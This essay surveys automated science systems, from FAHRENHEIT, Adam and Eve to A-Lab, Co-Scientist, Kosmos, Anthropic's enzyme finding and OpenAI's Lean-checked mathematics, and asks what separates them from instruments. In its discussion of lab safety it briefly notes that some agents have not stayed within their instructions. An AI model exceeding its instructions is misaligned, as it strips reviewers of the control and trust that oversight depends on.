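At least one program collected its own data before Adam measured yeast. King credits Jan Żytkow, one of BACON's developers, with the first AI system to control laboratory equipment directly. Żytkow, Zhu and Hussam connected FAHRENHEIT, a descendant of BACON, to an electrochemical cell (*Automated Discovery in a Chemistry Laboratory*, 1990). FAHRENHEIT designed the measurements, a second computer ran them, and FAHRENHEIT fitted formulas to the results.

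The cell detected traces of cadmium, lead and copper in a liquid. It stepped through a range of voltages, added a short pulse at each step and recorded how much the pulse changed the current. Each metal produces a peak when these changes are plotted against voltage. The peak's position identifies the metal and its height gives the concentration, but both also depend on the size of the pulse.

The electrode was a hanging drop of mercury, which deteriorates with use. FAHRENHEIT repeated one measurement 20 times in two hours and worked out how long the results stayed steady. The team then decided to use each drop for seven runs. Next, FAHRENHEIT tried seven pulse sizes in 50 minutes and found formulas for how the peaks moved and grew. The formulas matched a chemist's results within experimental error. The team estimated that one minute of the program's analysis replaced more than a day's work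 by a research assistant.

Real measurements also exposed a weakness in BACON that had not appeared with clean data. BACON used the same margin of error for every quantity. Suppose the margin is 0.1 and a quantity V takes the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. V varies by more than the margin, but V⁴ takes the values 0.0016, 0.0256 and 0.0625. These differ by less than 0.1, so BACON treats V⁴ as constant. FAHRENHEIT avoided this by calculating a separate error for each quantity.

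People still prepared the samples, changed the mercury, moved the program from one study to the next and chose pulse size as the variable. Collins's objection that people had filtered BACON's data therefore applies only partly to FAHRENHEIT, but the program was fitting curves and had no rival explanations to choose between.

### How the first yeast robot chose its experiments

King's team at Aberystwyth built a robot that chose between explanations. Accounts of the robot Adam often conflate it with an earlier, partly automated robot, whose results appeared in 2004. The team installed Adam at the end of 2005. The method for choosing experiments at low cost comes from the earlier robot.

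Yeast needs the aromatic amino acids phenylalanine, tyrosine and tryptophan. It makes them through a series of chemical reactions, each of which depends on an enzyme, and genes encode the enzymes. In *The Robot Scientist Project*, King, Young and colleagues (2005) describe writing these reactions as statements in Prolog, a logic programming language. From these, the program could infer that a yeast cell will grow if and only if there is a path from its nutrients to all three amino acids.

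The team gave the program the reactions but not which gene went with which enzyme. To find out, the robot grew mutant yeast that lacked one gene and tested which added nutrients restored its growth. Craven (2009), in the lecture slides *Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project*, gives the results for a gene called YPR060C. Yeast turns a compound called chorismate into two others. One is prephenate, which leads to phenylalanine and tyrosine, and the other is anthranilate, which leads to tryptophan. The mutant doesn't grow on the basic medium, and two possible hypotheses would explain this:

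- The gene encodes the enzyme that turns chorismate into prephenate, so the mutant lacks phenylalanine and tyrosine.
- The gene encodes the enzyme that turns chorismate into anthranilate, so the mutant lacks tryptophan.

Adding prephenate distinguishes the two hypotheses. If the prephenate hypothesis is right, the mutant should now grow, but if the anthranilate hypothesis is right, it will still lack tryptophan. The mutant grew, so the anthranilate hypothesis is wrong.

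Chemicals differ a lot in price. In a table from Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments*, the most expensive of nine costs over 900 times as much as the cheapest. The program therefore gave each hypothesis a probability, based on how well it explained the results so far, and estimated a total cost for each possible experiment:

expected cost = C + p × M × J₁ + (1 − p) × M × J₂

C is the price of the experiment, and p is the probability that the yeast will grow, which is the sum of the probabilities of the hypotheses that predict growth. M is the average price of the other experiments. J₁ is roughly the number of further experiments needed to find the right hypothesis if the yeast grows, and J₂ is the number if it doesn't. For n equally likely hypotheses, J is log₂ n rounded up, which is 0 for one hypothesis, 1 for two, and 2 for three or four.

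Suppose there are four equally likely hypotheses and M is £100. A £10 experiment that tests one of them against the other three has an expected cost of 10 + ¼ × 100 × 0 + ¾ × 100 × 2, or £160. A £20 experiment that divides them into two pairs has an expected cost of 20 + ½ × 100 × 1 + ½ × 100 × 1, or £120. The program chooses the £20 experiment because it is likely to save money later. After the experiment, the program removes the hypotheses that the result contradicts, revises the probabilities of the others and calculates again.

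The team tested this method on eight genes whose functions biologists already knew. Nine chemicals, used singly or in pairs, made 360 experiments possible. Running them all would have taken about 180 days, so the team allowed only five rounds. *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King, Whelan and colleagues, 2004) reports that the method cost a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. Craven quotes the paper's finding that the robot needed about as many rounds as the best of nine graduate computer scientists and biologists.

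The comparison with random choice is weaker evidence that the robot chose well, because random choice sometimes selects the most expensive chemical for no reason. The comparison with the graduates is stronger evidence, although the task had a known answer and a correct map of the reactions. People also moved the plates of yeast in and out of the incubators. For five of the eight genes, the available chemicals couldn't narrow the answer to one enzyme, so the team accepted a set of enzymes as the solution.

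### What Adam discovered

Adam moved its own plates and used a model of about 1,200 genes. According to Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, it could set up as many as 1,000 experiments a day. It looked for the genes behind orphan enzymes, which are enzymes that yeast must have but that biologists haven't matched to a gene. The *Supporting Online Material* for the team's 2009 study describes the procedure:

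1. Adam finds a reaction in its model that has no known gene and that yeast should need in order to grow normally.
2. It looks in a database for genes from other organisms that encode the same type of enzyme.
3. It searches for yeast genes with similar sequences. Each one becomes a hypothesis.
4. It picks chemicals from its stock that are within two reactions of the enzyme.
5. It grows normal yeast and yeast without the gene, each with and without the chemical. A plate has 96 wells, which allows 24 repeats of each combination.
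6. It tests statistically whether the chemical affects the two kinds of yeast differently. If it does, this supports the hypothesis.

One of these enzymes helps yeast make the amino acid lysine. Biologists had studied it since the 1950s without settling which genes encode it. Adam's database contained one gene for it, from a rat, and three yeast genes had similar sequences. Adam tested whether each of them encodes the enzyme, and the results supported all three hypotheses. The researchers then tested the proteins directly and concluded that two of the genes encode the enzyme and the third probably does too.

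These three hypotheses could all be true together, so they weren't rivals. The published procedure also doesn't include the cost calculation from 2004. Adam did repeat the 2004 experiments, with slightly better results, but the answers were already known. So the evidence that the robots could choose experiments well comes mainly from rediscovering known results, while the new knowledge came from a simpler procedure.

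Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. Twelve hypotheses with no earlier evidence passed a statistical test at the 5% level. For another six, the researchers found that other biologists had already published good evidence. Adam's database didn't include that evidence, so Adam's agreement with it was a useful check on the method. Of the last two hypotheses, one failed the statistical test and the other was probably a mistake.

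Passing at the 5% level means that a result this strong would occur less than one time in 20 if deleting the gene made no difference. About one of the 20 hypotheses could pass by luck, but twelve is very unlikely. A more serious limit is that the test only shows that deleting the gene changes how the yeast responds to the chemical, not that the gene encodes the enzyme. The researchers tested this directly for three genes, and only two of those were among the twelve new results.

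Adam's probable mistake was its prediction that the gene YIL033C encodes the enzyme glutaminase. All 11 chemicals it tested had the predicted effect, and the probability of such a result by chance was below 1 in 10,000. But biologists already had good evidence that the gene encodes part of a protein that controls other enzymes, and this role may be enough to explain the results. Adam's model included no control mechanisms, so Adam couldn't generate this explanation or design an experiment to test it. The researchers found the problem by reading the literature, though they add that the gene may do both jobs.

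Adam's designers decided in advance that it would study orphan enzymes in yeast through growth experiments, and they supplied the model, the database and the stock of chemicals. According to the University of Cambridge, two biologists there helped build the model and set the growth conditions. Every hypothesis had the form "this gene encodes an enzyme of that type", and Adam could only fill in the gene and the type.

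In *Automating Science*, King, Schuler Costa and colleagues concede that Lovelace's objection has "real teeth" because Adam and its successor are far from seeking out their own scientific problems. They reply that the robots learn from observing the physical world, so their conclusions don't follow from the program alone. This is true, but a thermometer's reading doesn't follow from its design alone either. A better reply is that Adam also worked out which 20 claims were worth testing and what to test them with, whereas a thermometer's user has to make those choices.

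### Eve and the search for a better result

King's next robot, Eve, looked for drugs against tropical diseases. A standard drug screen tests every compound in a large collection, without using early results to choose later tests. Eve could do this too, but the OECD describes two other modes. In one, Eve retested promising compounds to weed out false positives. In the other, it fitted a formula that predicted a compound's activity from its chemical structure, used the formula to pick new compounds to test, and improved it with the results. In most circumstances, this cost less than testing every compound.

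Eve's method for choosing the next compound balances testing those likely to be active against exploring those it is less certain about. Suppose the formula predicts an activity of 80 for one compound, give or take 5, and 60 for another, give or take 40. The first is the safer choice, but the second might be much better, and testing it would give Eve more information about an unfamiliar kind of structure.

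King and his colleagues cite TNP-470, an anti-cancer compound, as one of Eve's validated discoveries. The compound strongly blocks an enzyme in one of the parasites that cause malaria. *Automating the practice of science* names triclosan, an antimicrobial found in toothpaste, as Eve's most significant find. In both cases, people had chosen the disease and decided what counted as success.

King considers Adam the ancestor of AI scientists and Eve the ancestor of self-driving laboratories. Adam tested claims about how yeast works, while Eve searched for compounds that scored well. Eve's formulas were also hypotheses, because they made predictions about untested compounds and could be wrong, as GOLEM's rules for proteins could. But Eve needed a formula only to find better compounds, and a formula can help with that even if nobody knows why it works.

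*Embodied Science* (Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of self-driving laboratories in general. When an experiment gives an unexpected result, these systems adjust the temperature or the mixture and try again, without checking whether some assumption about the chemistry is wrong.

### A-Lab and the compounds that may not have been new

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders. In 2023 Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 new compounds, out of 58 targets, in 17 days. The targets came from databases of compounds that should be stable according to calculations.

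For each target compound, software proposed a recipe based on published ones. Robots mixed the ingredients, heated them in a furnace and put the product in an X-ray machine. Software used the pattern of scattered X-rays to estimate which compounds the powder contained. If the powder contained too little of the target, the system tried a different recipe.

In 2024 a group of chemists including Josh Leeman, Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop reviewed A-Lab's products and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. Their main objection was that the predicted targets were all ordered crystals, but about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered versions that chemists already knew. In an ordered crystal, atoms of two metals might occupy separate positions in a regular arrangement, while in the disordered version they share the same positions at random. The two versions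 contain the same elements in the same proportions, and their X-ray patterns can look very similar.

They also said that automated analysis of such X-ray patterns wasn't yet reliable. Ceder accepted that people could analyse the patterns more carefully than the software had, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do. This is a reasonable defence of the robotic work, since the robots did mix and heat the powders without people. It doesn't support the claim that the compounds were new, which depended on the analysis.

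A-Lab's problem resembles Adam's probable mistake. The data fitted the hypothesis the software was testing, but the software didn't check another explanation that specialists knew about. A chemist using an ordinary X-ray machine can make the same error, but in a closed loop the error also affects which experiments run next. Once A-Lab's software had counted a target as made, there was no reason for the system to try another recipe for it.

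### Language models in the laboratory

FAHRENHEIT, Adam, Eve and A-Lab could each do only the kinds of experiment their designers had programmed. Language models made it possible to give laboratory equipment instructions in ordinary English. Coscientist, an early example that Daniil Boiko and colleagues described in 2023, used GPT-4 to search the internet, read equipment manuals and write code for a liquid-handling robot. In one demonstration it planned and ran two well-known reactions that join carbon atoms, and chemical analysis found the expected products. When it used the wrong name for a command, it looked up the correct one in the manual.

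The reactions Coscientist ran were already in textbooks, so its work was evidence of flexibility, not of discovery. Zhuang and colleagues class it as a system that carries out experiments when instructed. They say such systems use results to improve their work on the current task but don't build up knowledge from one task to the next.

Later projects were much larger. The website Live in the Future reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 directed 36,000 experiments at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, in a laboratory with 70 robots. The experiments made a fluorescent protein using the machinery of cells but no living cells, partly to get below the best published cost of $698 per gram. They ran in six rounds and produced 150,000 data points.

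That is an average of 6,000 experiments per round, so GPT-5 had only five opportunities to use one round's results in planning the next, compared with four for the 2004 yeast robot. The totals also don't show whether GPT-5 chose its experiments well. Testing that would require comparing it with simpler strategies using the same equipment and number of rounds, as King's team did in 2004. Because people supplied the objective, the project is more like Eve than Adam, even though a language model can discuss hypotheses about almost anything.

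A project that used optical equipment instead of a wet laboratory had a more open goal. In *Socratic agents for autonomous scientific discovery in high-dimensional physical systems*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) connected AHOIS, a group of language-model agents, to a laser, a camera and an optical fibre. The fibre scrambles light, so an object lit through it produces a speckled pattern instead of a picture. The researchers asked AHOIS what else the equipment could do, without suggesting a task or a measure of success.

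One agent proposed that the speckle might contain enough information to identify an object without reconstructing an image of it. A critic agent asked whether the pattern might only reflect the total amount of light. AHOIS then set three conditions: different objects had to give different patterns, the patterns had to vary in many independent ways, and the readings had to use a good part of the detector's range. It ran the experiment and found that the patterns varied in about 57 independent ways.

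AHOIS then trained a small program to identify objects from 256 light readings per object. The program got 77% of handwritten digits and 83% of items of clothing right. Guessing would get 10% right in either case, so the readings carry information about the objects. But this is a poor way to recognise digits, because ordinary programs get well over 95% right from the original pictures.

AHOIS chose its own question within the limits of the equipment, which Adam couldn't do. It is harder to tell how much of the idea was its own. Zeng and colleagues cite earlier research showing that light scrambled in this way can encode information, and the language model may have learned about it in training. The agents also achieved their results under the supervision of a person who could veto unsafe actions, correct plans that the equipment couldn't carry out and comment on uncertain interpretations.

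### The argument from physical consequence

All of these systems move liquids, heat powders or shine lasers, whereas a thermometer only gives a reading. One could argue from King's contrast between a false sentence and a wrong command that this is a difference in kind. A person about to act on a false reading has a chance to notice the mistake first, but a wrong command may do harm before anyone notices, so people need different grounds for trusting a system that issues commands.

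The argument applies just as well to a thermostat. If it is sound, the difference in kind is between thermometers and thermostats, and AI scientists belong in the same category as thermostats.

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, shows that a machine can cause serious physical harm without any autonomy. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients, at least three of whom died. The machine could treat patients with a weak beam of electrons, or with X-rays, which it produced by firing a much stronger beam at a metal target. If an operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry to electrons, a software fault could leave the beam at X-ray strength with the target out of the way, so that the strong beam hit the patient directly.

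A doctor prescribed each Therac-25 treatment and an operator typed it in, so the machine chose nothing. The operator's presence didn't prevent the accidents. In one of them, the display showed a cryptic error message and a dose far lower than the one delivered, so the operator told the machine to continue and the patient received a second overdose. The argument depends on a person in between being able to catch a mistake, which takes accurate information and enough time.

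An earlier model had hardware safeguards that blocked the beam when the settings didn't match, but the Therac-25's manufacturer left these out and relied on software. Such safeguards are the usual protection against physical danger, and they can be as simple as a fuse that cuts the power if a kettle boils dry. They work whether or not the controller is right, so nobody has to trust it completely. Physical consequences alone therefore require people to do more of their checking before the machine runs and to build in limits for when it goes wrong, which is a stricter version of what instrument makers already do.

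Letting a machine choose its experiments doesn't necessarily add much danger. The yeast robot of 2004 chose for itself, but only from 360 possible experiments that people had already approved. A biologist could have read the whole list in an afternoon, and the robot's worst decision would have wasted some expensive chemicals.

This is no longer possible when a language model can write any instructions that the equipment will accept. Suppose a laboratory stocks both bleach and ammonia. A limit on how much of each liquid the robot can pour will prevent a flood, but it won't stop the robot from mixing the two, which produces toxic gas even though pouring either one alone is safe. The laboratory could ban that mixture, but nobody can list every dangerous sequence of steps in advance.

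Someone therefore has to judge the plans, as AHOIS's supervisor did. But at one minute per experiment, a person would need 100 hours to check one round of 6,000. In practice, a reviewer would approve the general plan for the round and rely on the system to fill in the details safely. The reviewer would need evidence about how the system behaves when it has a choice, including whether it stays within its instructions, which some agents on computer networks haven't done.

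A laboratory manager needs similar evidence about a new technician, and usually gets it by closely supervising the technician's first experiments. Testing a machine against known cases can supply some of this evidence, but only for situations that someone thought to include. People do need different grounds for trust here, because the machine's choices are open-ended and have physical effects. Responsibility doesn't change in the same way. If the robot mixes bleach and ammonia, the people who stocked both and let it run unsupervised are accountable.

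## Case reports: findings credited to language-model systems

Most findings credited to language models came from systems that handled only text, code and data, while people did any laboratory work. The evidence for these findings is mainly case reports. In medicine, a case report is a doctor's account of one patient, and it can show that a treatment worked once but not how often it works. An account of one AI finding has the same limit, and the company that built the system usually wrote it. But it can record details that a test score leaves out, such as what people typed in.

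### Co-Scientist and the stolen tails

In February 2025 Google announced Co-Scientist, a group of language-model agents that proposes hypotheses. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) classes it with systems whose agents criticise each other's proposals and improve them in rounds, while human experts oversee them. One agent writes hypotheses, another reviews them, and a third compares pairs of them in a tournament of simulated debates. The winners gain points under the Elo system, which is used to rate chess players. A hypothesis with a high rating has therefore done well with language models as judges, but it may still be false.

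José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London tried Co-Scientist on a problem they had already solved but not published: how the same stretches of DNA got into many species of bacteria. These stretches move between bacteria with the help of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head, which holds its DNA, and a tail, which attaches to a bacterium and fits only some species. The stretches of DNA can make heads for themselves but not tails. The group's experiments had shown that the heads pick up tails from various phages, including some that infect other species.

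After about two days, Co-Scientist ranked this explanation first. Penadés told the BBC that he had asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and that the company said it did not. He also said that the system's other hypotheses were reasonable and that his group had begun working on one.

New Scientist qualified this account in March 2025, reporting that the same group had published a paper in 2023 whose title said that these elements steal phage tails to spread. The researchers then thought an element could only take tails from a phage in the same cell, but they later found that heads can also pick up loose tails outside it. Penadés told the magazine that all the pieces of the answer had been in print and that the system had put them together. The system may even have had an advantage if it was not limited by the researchers' same-cell assumption.

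The match is fairly good evidence that Co-Scientist didn't copy the answer, but it doesn't show that the answer was hard to reach. The question also helped. Someone who knows the answer can write a clear, well-aimed question without meaning to give anything away, and a scientist who starts from a puzzling result rarely has such a question. People recognised the top hypothesis as correct because they had already done the experiments. Without those, it would have been one of several plausible suggestions.

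### Robin and a drug for the eye

Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, took results back from the laboratory and used them to propose more experiments. Its best-known case, from May 2025, concerns dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss in older people. A layer of cells behind the retina normally engulfs the debris that the light-sensing cells shed. When that layer fails, the light-sensing cells die too. The work went like this:

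1. People named the disease.
2. Robin searched the literature and proposed helping the cells to engulf more debris. It also proposed a laboratory test for this and a ranked list of drugs.
3. People tested a first set of drugs on cells in dishes.
4. Robin analysed the measurements and picked out Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK. It suggested finding out which genes the drug affects.
5. People did that experiment. Robin's analysis pointed to a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells.
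6. Robin proposed more drugs and people tested them. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already prescribed for glaucoma.

Robin is a tool by King's criterion, because people carried the results from one step to the next. Yet it did more of the reasoning than A-Lab, whose loop ran without people. Robin's loop needed people to handle cells and liquids. A robot could in principle take over that work without making Robin any better at forming hypotheses, which is a reason to doubt that closing the loop makes a system different in kind.

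FutureHouse claimed that nobody had proposed ripasudil, a ROCK blocker, for this disease before. The novelty is narrow, because researchers had already studied ROCK blockers for other eye diseases. The developers' own team tested the drug on cells, so it is a candidate treatment for this disease, not an established one.

### Kosmos and its seven discoveries

Edison Scientific, a company that grew out of FutureHouse, released Kosmos in November 2025. A scientist gives it a research objective and a dataset. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) explain that the system then works in cycles, each with up to ten tasks running in parallel, some searching the literature and others analysing the data. It adds summaries of the results to a structured record of the run, called a world model, which it uses to choose the next tasks. When it judges the objective complete, it writes three or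 four reports in which every statement links to a paper or to the code behind it. A run lasts up to 12 hours, and on average the system reads 1,500 papers and runs 42,000 lines of code.

To measure accuracy, the team took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to reproduce each one or find support for it in the literature, without seeing Kosmos's code or sources. The scientists found 79.4% of the statements to be supported. The rate was 85.5% for statements from data analysis, 82.1% for statements from the literature, and 57.9% for statements that combined the two into an interpretation. These percentages match counts of 47 out of 55, 23 out of 28 and 11 out of 19. With only 19 interpretive statements, the true rate for that type could easily be anywhere from about 36% to 77%, but even 77% is below the rates for the other two types. People who use an instrument such as a thermometer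 do this interpretation themselves.

Mitchener and colleagues also estimate that a run does 4.1 months of an expert's work. They allow 15 minutes for each paper and two hours for each data analysis, with an average of 166 analyses per run, for a total of about 700 hours. This is how long a person would take to do the same tasks, though a good scientist might have answered the question after reading thirty papers.

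Three of the seven reported discoveries reproduce earlier findings. In one, Kosmos received measurements of small molecules in the brains of mice, some of which researchers had cooled in a way that protects the brain from injury, and was asked which chemical changes might explain the protection. Kosmos concluded that the cooled brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA, as the researchers had concluded in then-unpublished work. For the 15 molecules that changed most, its figures matched theirs almost perfectly (R² = 0.998). Both analyses used the same measurements, so this match mainly shows that Kosmos calculated correctly. The fact that Kosmos picked out the same process from among many is more informative.

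Kosmos went further and argued that the brains weren't also making these building blocks from scratch. Mitchener and his colleagues accept that the data can't establish this, because they give the amount of each molecule at one moment and not the rate at which cells make it. (The level of water in a bath doesn't show how fast the tap is running.)

The paper distinguishes the three reproductions by whether the language models could have learned the findings in training. Two of the findings were unpublished or too recent for that. Kosmos didn't open the published paper on the third finding during the run, but its language models could have learned it in training. Of the four remaining discoveries, two add new support for existing discoveries and one is a method of analysis. The last is about how neurons age, and the team describes it as a discovery no human researcher had made.

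People had chosen the question and collected all the data before Kosmos started. Kosmos could choose what to analyze next but not what to measure next, so it had no way to get missing data it needed, such as the rates in the mouse brains.

### The enzyme system and the Copenhagen group

Anthropic's molecular biology laboratory gave its model, Claude, a looser question. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, people asked for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and supplied five known ones. About 950 agents then searched a large database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found over 200,000 genes for such enzymes and narrowed them to 3,500, then to 20.

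A Claude agent found a row of short, repeating pieces of DNA in viruses that infect bacteria, next to a reverse transcriptase gene and a gene for an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic announced the system on 23 September 2026 under the name ART. People did all the laboratory experiments, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports, and nobody yet knows what the system does.

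This case goes beyond FunSearch in that nobody had written down what would make an enzyme interesting, whereas FunSearch's developers wrote a program to identify good answers. The agent noticed something odd beside the thing it had to look for, much as Bell Burnell noticed the scuff of ink on her chart.

Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same systems for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, gives his account. He first came across the enzymes in 2022, and his group nicknamed them jumbotrons. He had used Claude for years and had given it drafts of his dissertation and of an unpublished manuscript about the enzymes. His group had also analysed the same 2022 experiment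 that Anthropic's agents used to show that infected microbes produce that RNA. Mestre can't be sure that his work guided the agents, but he doubts that they could otherwise have found such rare systems so quickly.

Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists couldn't see those transcripts, and that it knew of no published description of the system. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, the company accepts that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme, and claims credit only for discovering the pattern of repeats beside it. NDTV finds no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's material.

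A match with unpublished work counted in Co-Scientist's favour, but here it is grounds for suspicion because the work could have reached the model. Outsiders can't tell from the finding itself whether it did. They would need the full logs of the search and records of the training data, or a repeat of the search using a model that Anthropic had finished training before Mestre uploaded his drafts. Information could also have reached the model without transcripts. A company that Mestre advised filed a patent application in 2023 covering a number of reverse transcriptases, including his. Patent offices usually publish applications after 18 months, so a later model could have learned something about the enzymes from it, though perhaps not about the repeats.

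A language model's finding may come from the data or from what other people have written about the data, so anyone who relies on it has to ask which. A nurse using a thermometer doesn't have to ask this, because the reading doesn't depend on what is written in the patient's notes. This difference changes the grounds for trust, which is one of the things that would make language models different in kind from instruments. But it doesn't make Claude more like a scientist, because a search engine also returns what people have written, and people don't call that a discovery.

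### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model it hadn't released, grouped into 372 families of related results. They include claimed solutions to famous problems such as the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science. According to the company's account in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model, mostly under one fixed procedure, and the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

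OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. It didn't publish the prompts, so readers can't tell whether each one only stated the problem or also included a page of hints about which methods to try. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland says people should treat the single-prompt claim as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

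It is also unclear who thought of all the problems. The famous ones came from people, often decades ago. But some are so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians doubt anyone at OpenAI had thought of them and suspect the model posed them itself. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't answer a question about this. If the mathematicians are right, this is the only system here that posed some of its own problems, and the public record of the release doesn't show that it did.

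According to OpenAI's own description of the collection, cited in *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), about 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The proportion was somewhat higher among the best-known problems. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) surveyed 38 prominent families and recorded a Lean proof of the main result for 19 of them. An AI did the first reading for that survey, and Xie didn't run any of the Lean code.

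OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, a day after releasing them, because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the company revised 14 more to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. OpenAI says an internal audit found the errors, but Infobae says outside experts found the sign error.

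Another set of checks suggests that such errors are common but often repairable. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes running a checking program, OSVerify, on eleven preprints in which OpenAI claimed progress on central problems. The program found a nontrivial mistake in every preprint. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes and experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions survived revision. OSVerify also found an error in another mathematician's draft after twelve rounds of checks by other AI systems had found nothing, so agreement among AI reviewers is weak evidence that a proof is right.

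Some of the manuscripts are also very hard to read. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), written by a mathematician, reports that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away if he had received it as a journal editor. If the proof is correct, mathematicians are in the same position as the physicists with Krenn's gravitational-wave detectors, who have a design that should work but don't know why.

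Other results may be useful before anyone has understood the whole proof. Xie took a lemma (an intermediate result) from a manuscript about a limited class of circuits and reports that combining it with standard methods extends the manuscript's main result to a much wider class. The proof is to appear in a separate paper. Xie's survey also lists a recurring pattern, "rediscovery without citation", in which a manuscript repeats a known idea without saying so.

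### What a checked proof settles

To check a proof in Lean, someone writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in Lean's formal language. A small program called the kernel then tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. The check is the same whether a person or a model wrote the proof, so Duede's worry about opaque models doesn't apply here.

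The kernel checks only the theorem someone has written in Lean, though, and that may not be the theorem in the paper. For example, "there is an even prime number" is true, because 2 is one, but "there is an even prime number greater than 2" is false. If a paper claims the second and its author leaves out "greater than 2" when translating it, Lean will accept a proof of the first instead. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's collection, in which the manuscript requires a certain object to be two-dimensional but the Lean version doesn't. OpenAI acknowledges the omission in its notes.

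People also make mistakes when formalising theorems, even when they review their work. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorems that researchers translated by hand and reviewed. AI systems then audited the translations and found mistakes in 11. For another seven, the original papers had left out an assumption, usually trivial, without which the theorem was false.

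The best-known mismatch between a written proof and its Lean code concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had shown that solutions can break down in finite time, and it released a paper with Lean code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares the two and finds places where the paper's claims go beyond what the Lean code proves. The code therefore doesn't guarantee the written proof, though it may still settle the problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, whose team found such a mismatch, thinks the code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

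Even a perfect translation doesn't show where the theorem came from. The kernel receives only a statement and a proof. The prompt, the number of failed attempts and the name of whoever suggested the approach wouldn't change the result. If one student copies a formal proof from another, Lean accepts both. Two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies it, and checking the proof can't help settle the dispute.

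Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI says it put its model to work on the Millennium Prize Problems, a set that includes Navier–Stokes, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one of them. So people also chose the problem, partly out of rivalry, and a reader couldn't tell that from the proof.

### Claims from late October and November

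On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results, including one on Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. Solving the relevant Millennium problem requires proving that the theory exists as sound mathematics and has a property called a mass gap. OpenAI said its model had proved the existence part, in 1,147 pages. A committee of five physicists withheld the pages to check them, then released them after about a month of criticism.

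Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, argues in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the proof leaves half of the problem unsolved. He also objects to OpenAI's statement that related material completes the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, because the construction has no Higgs field. By his account, the committee assessed the main part mostly by checking whether the Lean code agrees with the written claims. He questions whether those claims mean what OpenAI said they mean. Judging that requires knowledge of physics, so people still had to interpret the results even where a computer had checked the steps.

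A simpler case followed on 23 November, when OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP. This conjecture is, roughly, that some algebraic expressions are easy to define but impossible to compute efficiently. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), both came with Lean proofs and Anthropic's had passed three separately written checkers, although no full check by human mathematicians was on record. Leslie Valiant had stated the conjecture precisely in 1979, so there is much less room for dispute over what the companies had proved or who had posed the question.

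### The five points across the cases

| | Who sets the question? | Who fixes the form of the answer? | Who chooses the next step? | Who interprets the result? | What does the output do to the world? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist | People who knew the answer | Developers: a ranked list of hypotheses | The system, among its own hypotheses | People, from experiments they had done | Nothing by itself |
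| Robin | People named the disease; Robin chose a mechanism | Developers: drugs and tests for them | Robin proposed; people ran the tests | Robin, then people | Nothing by itself |
| Kosmos | The scientist who supplied the data | Developers: reports with linked evidence | Kosmos, within the dataset | Kosmos, then specialists | Nothing by itself |
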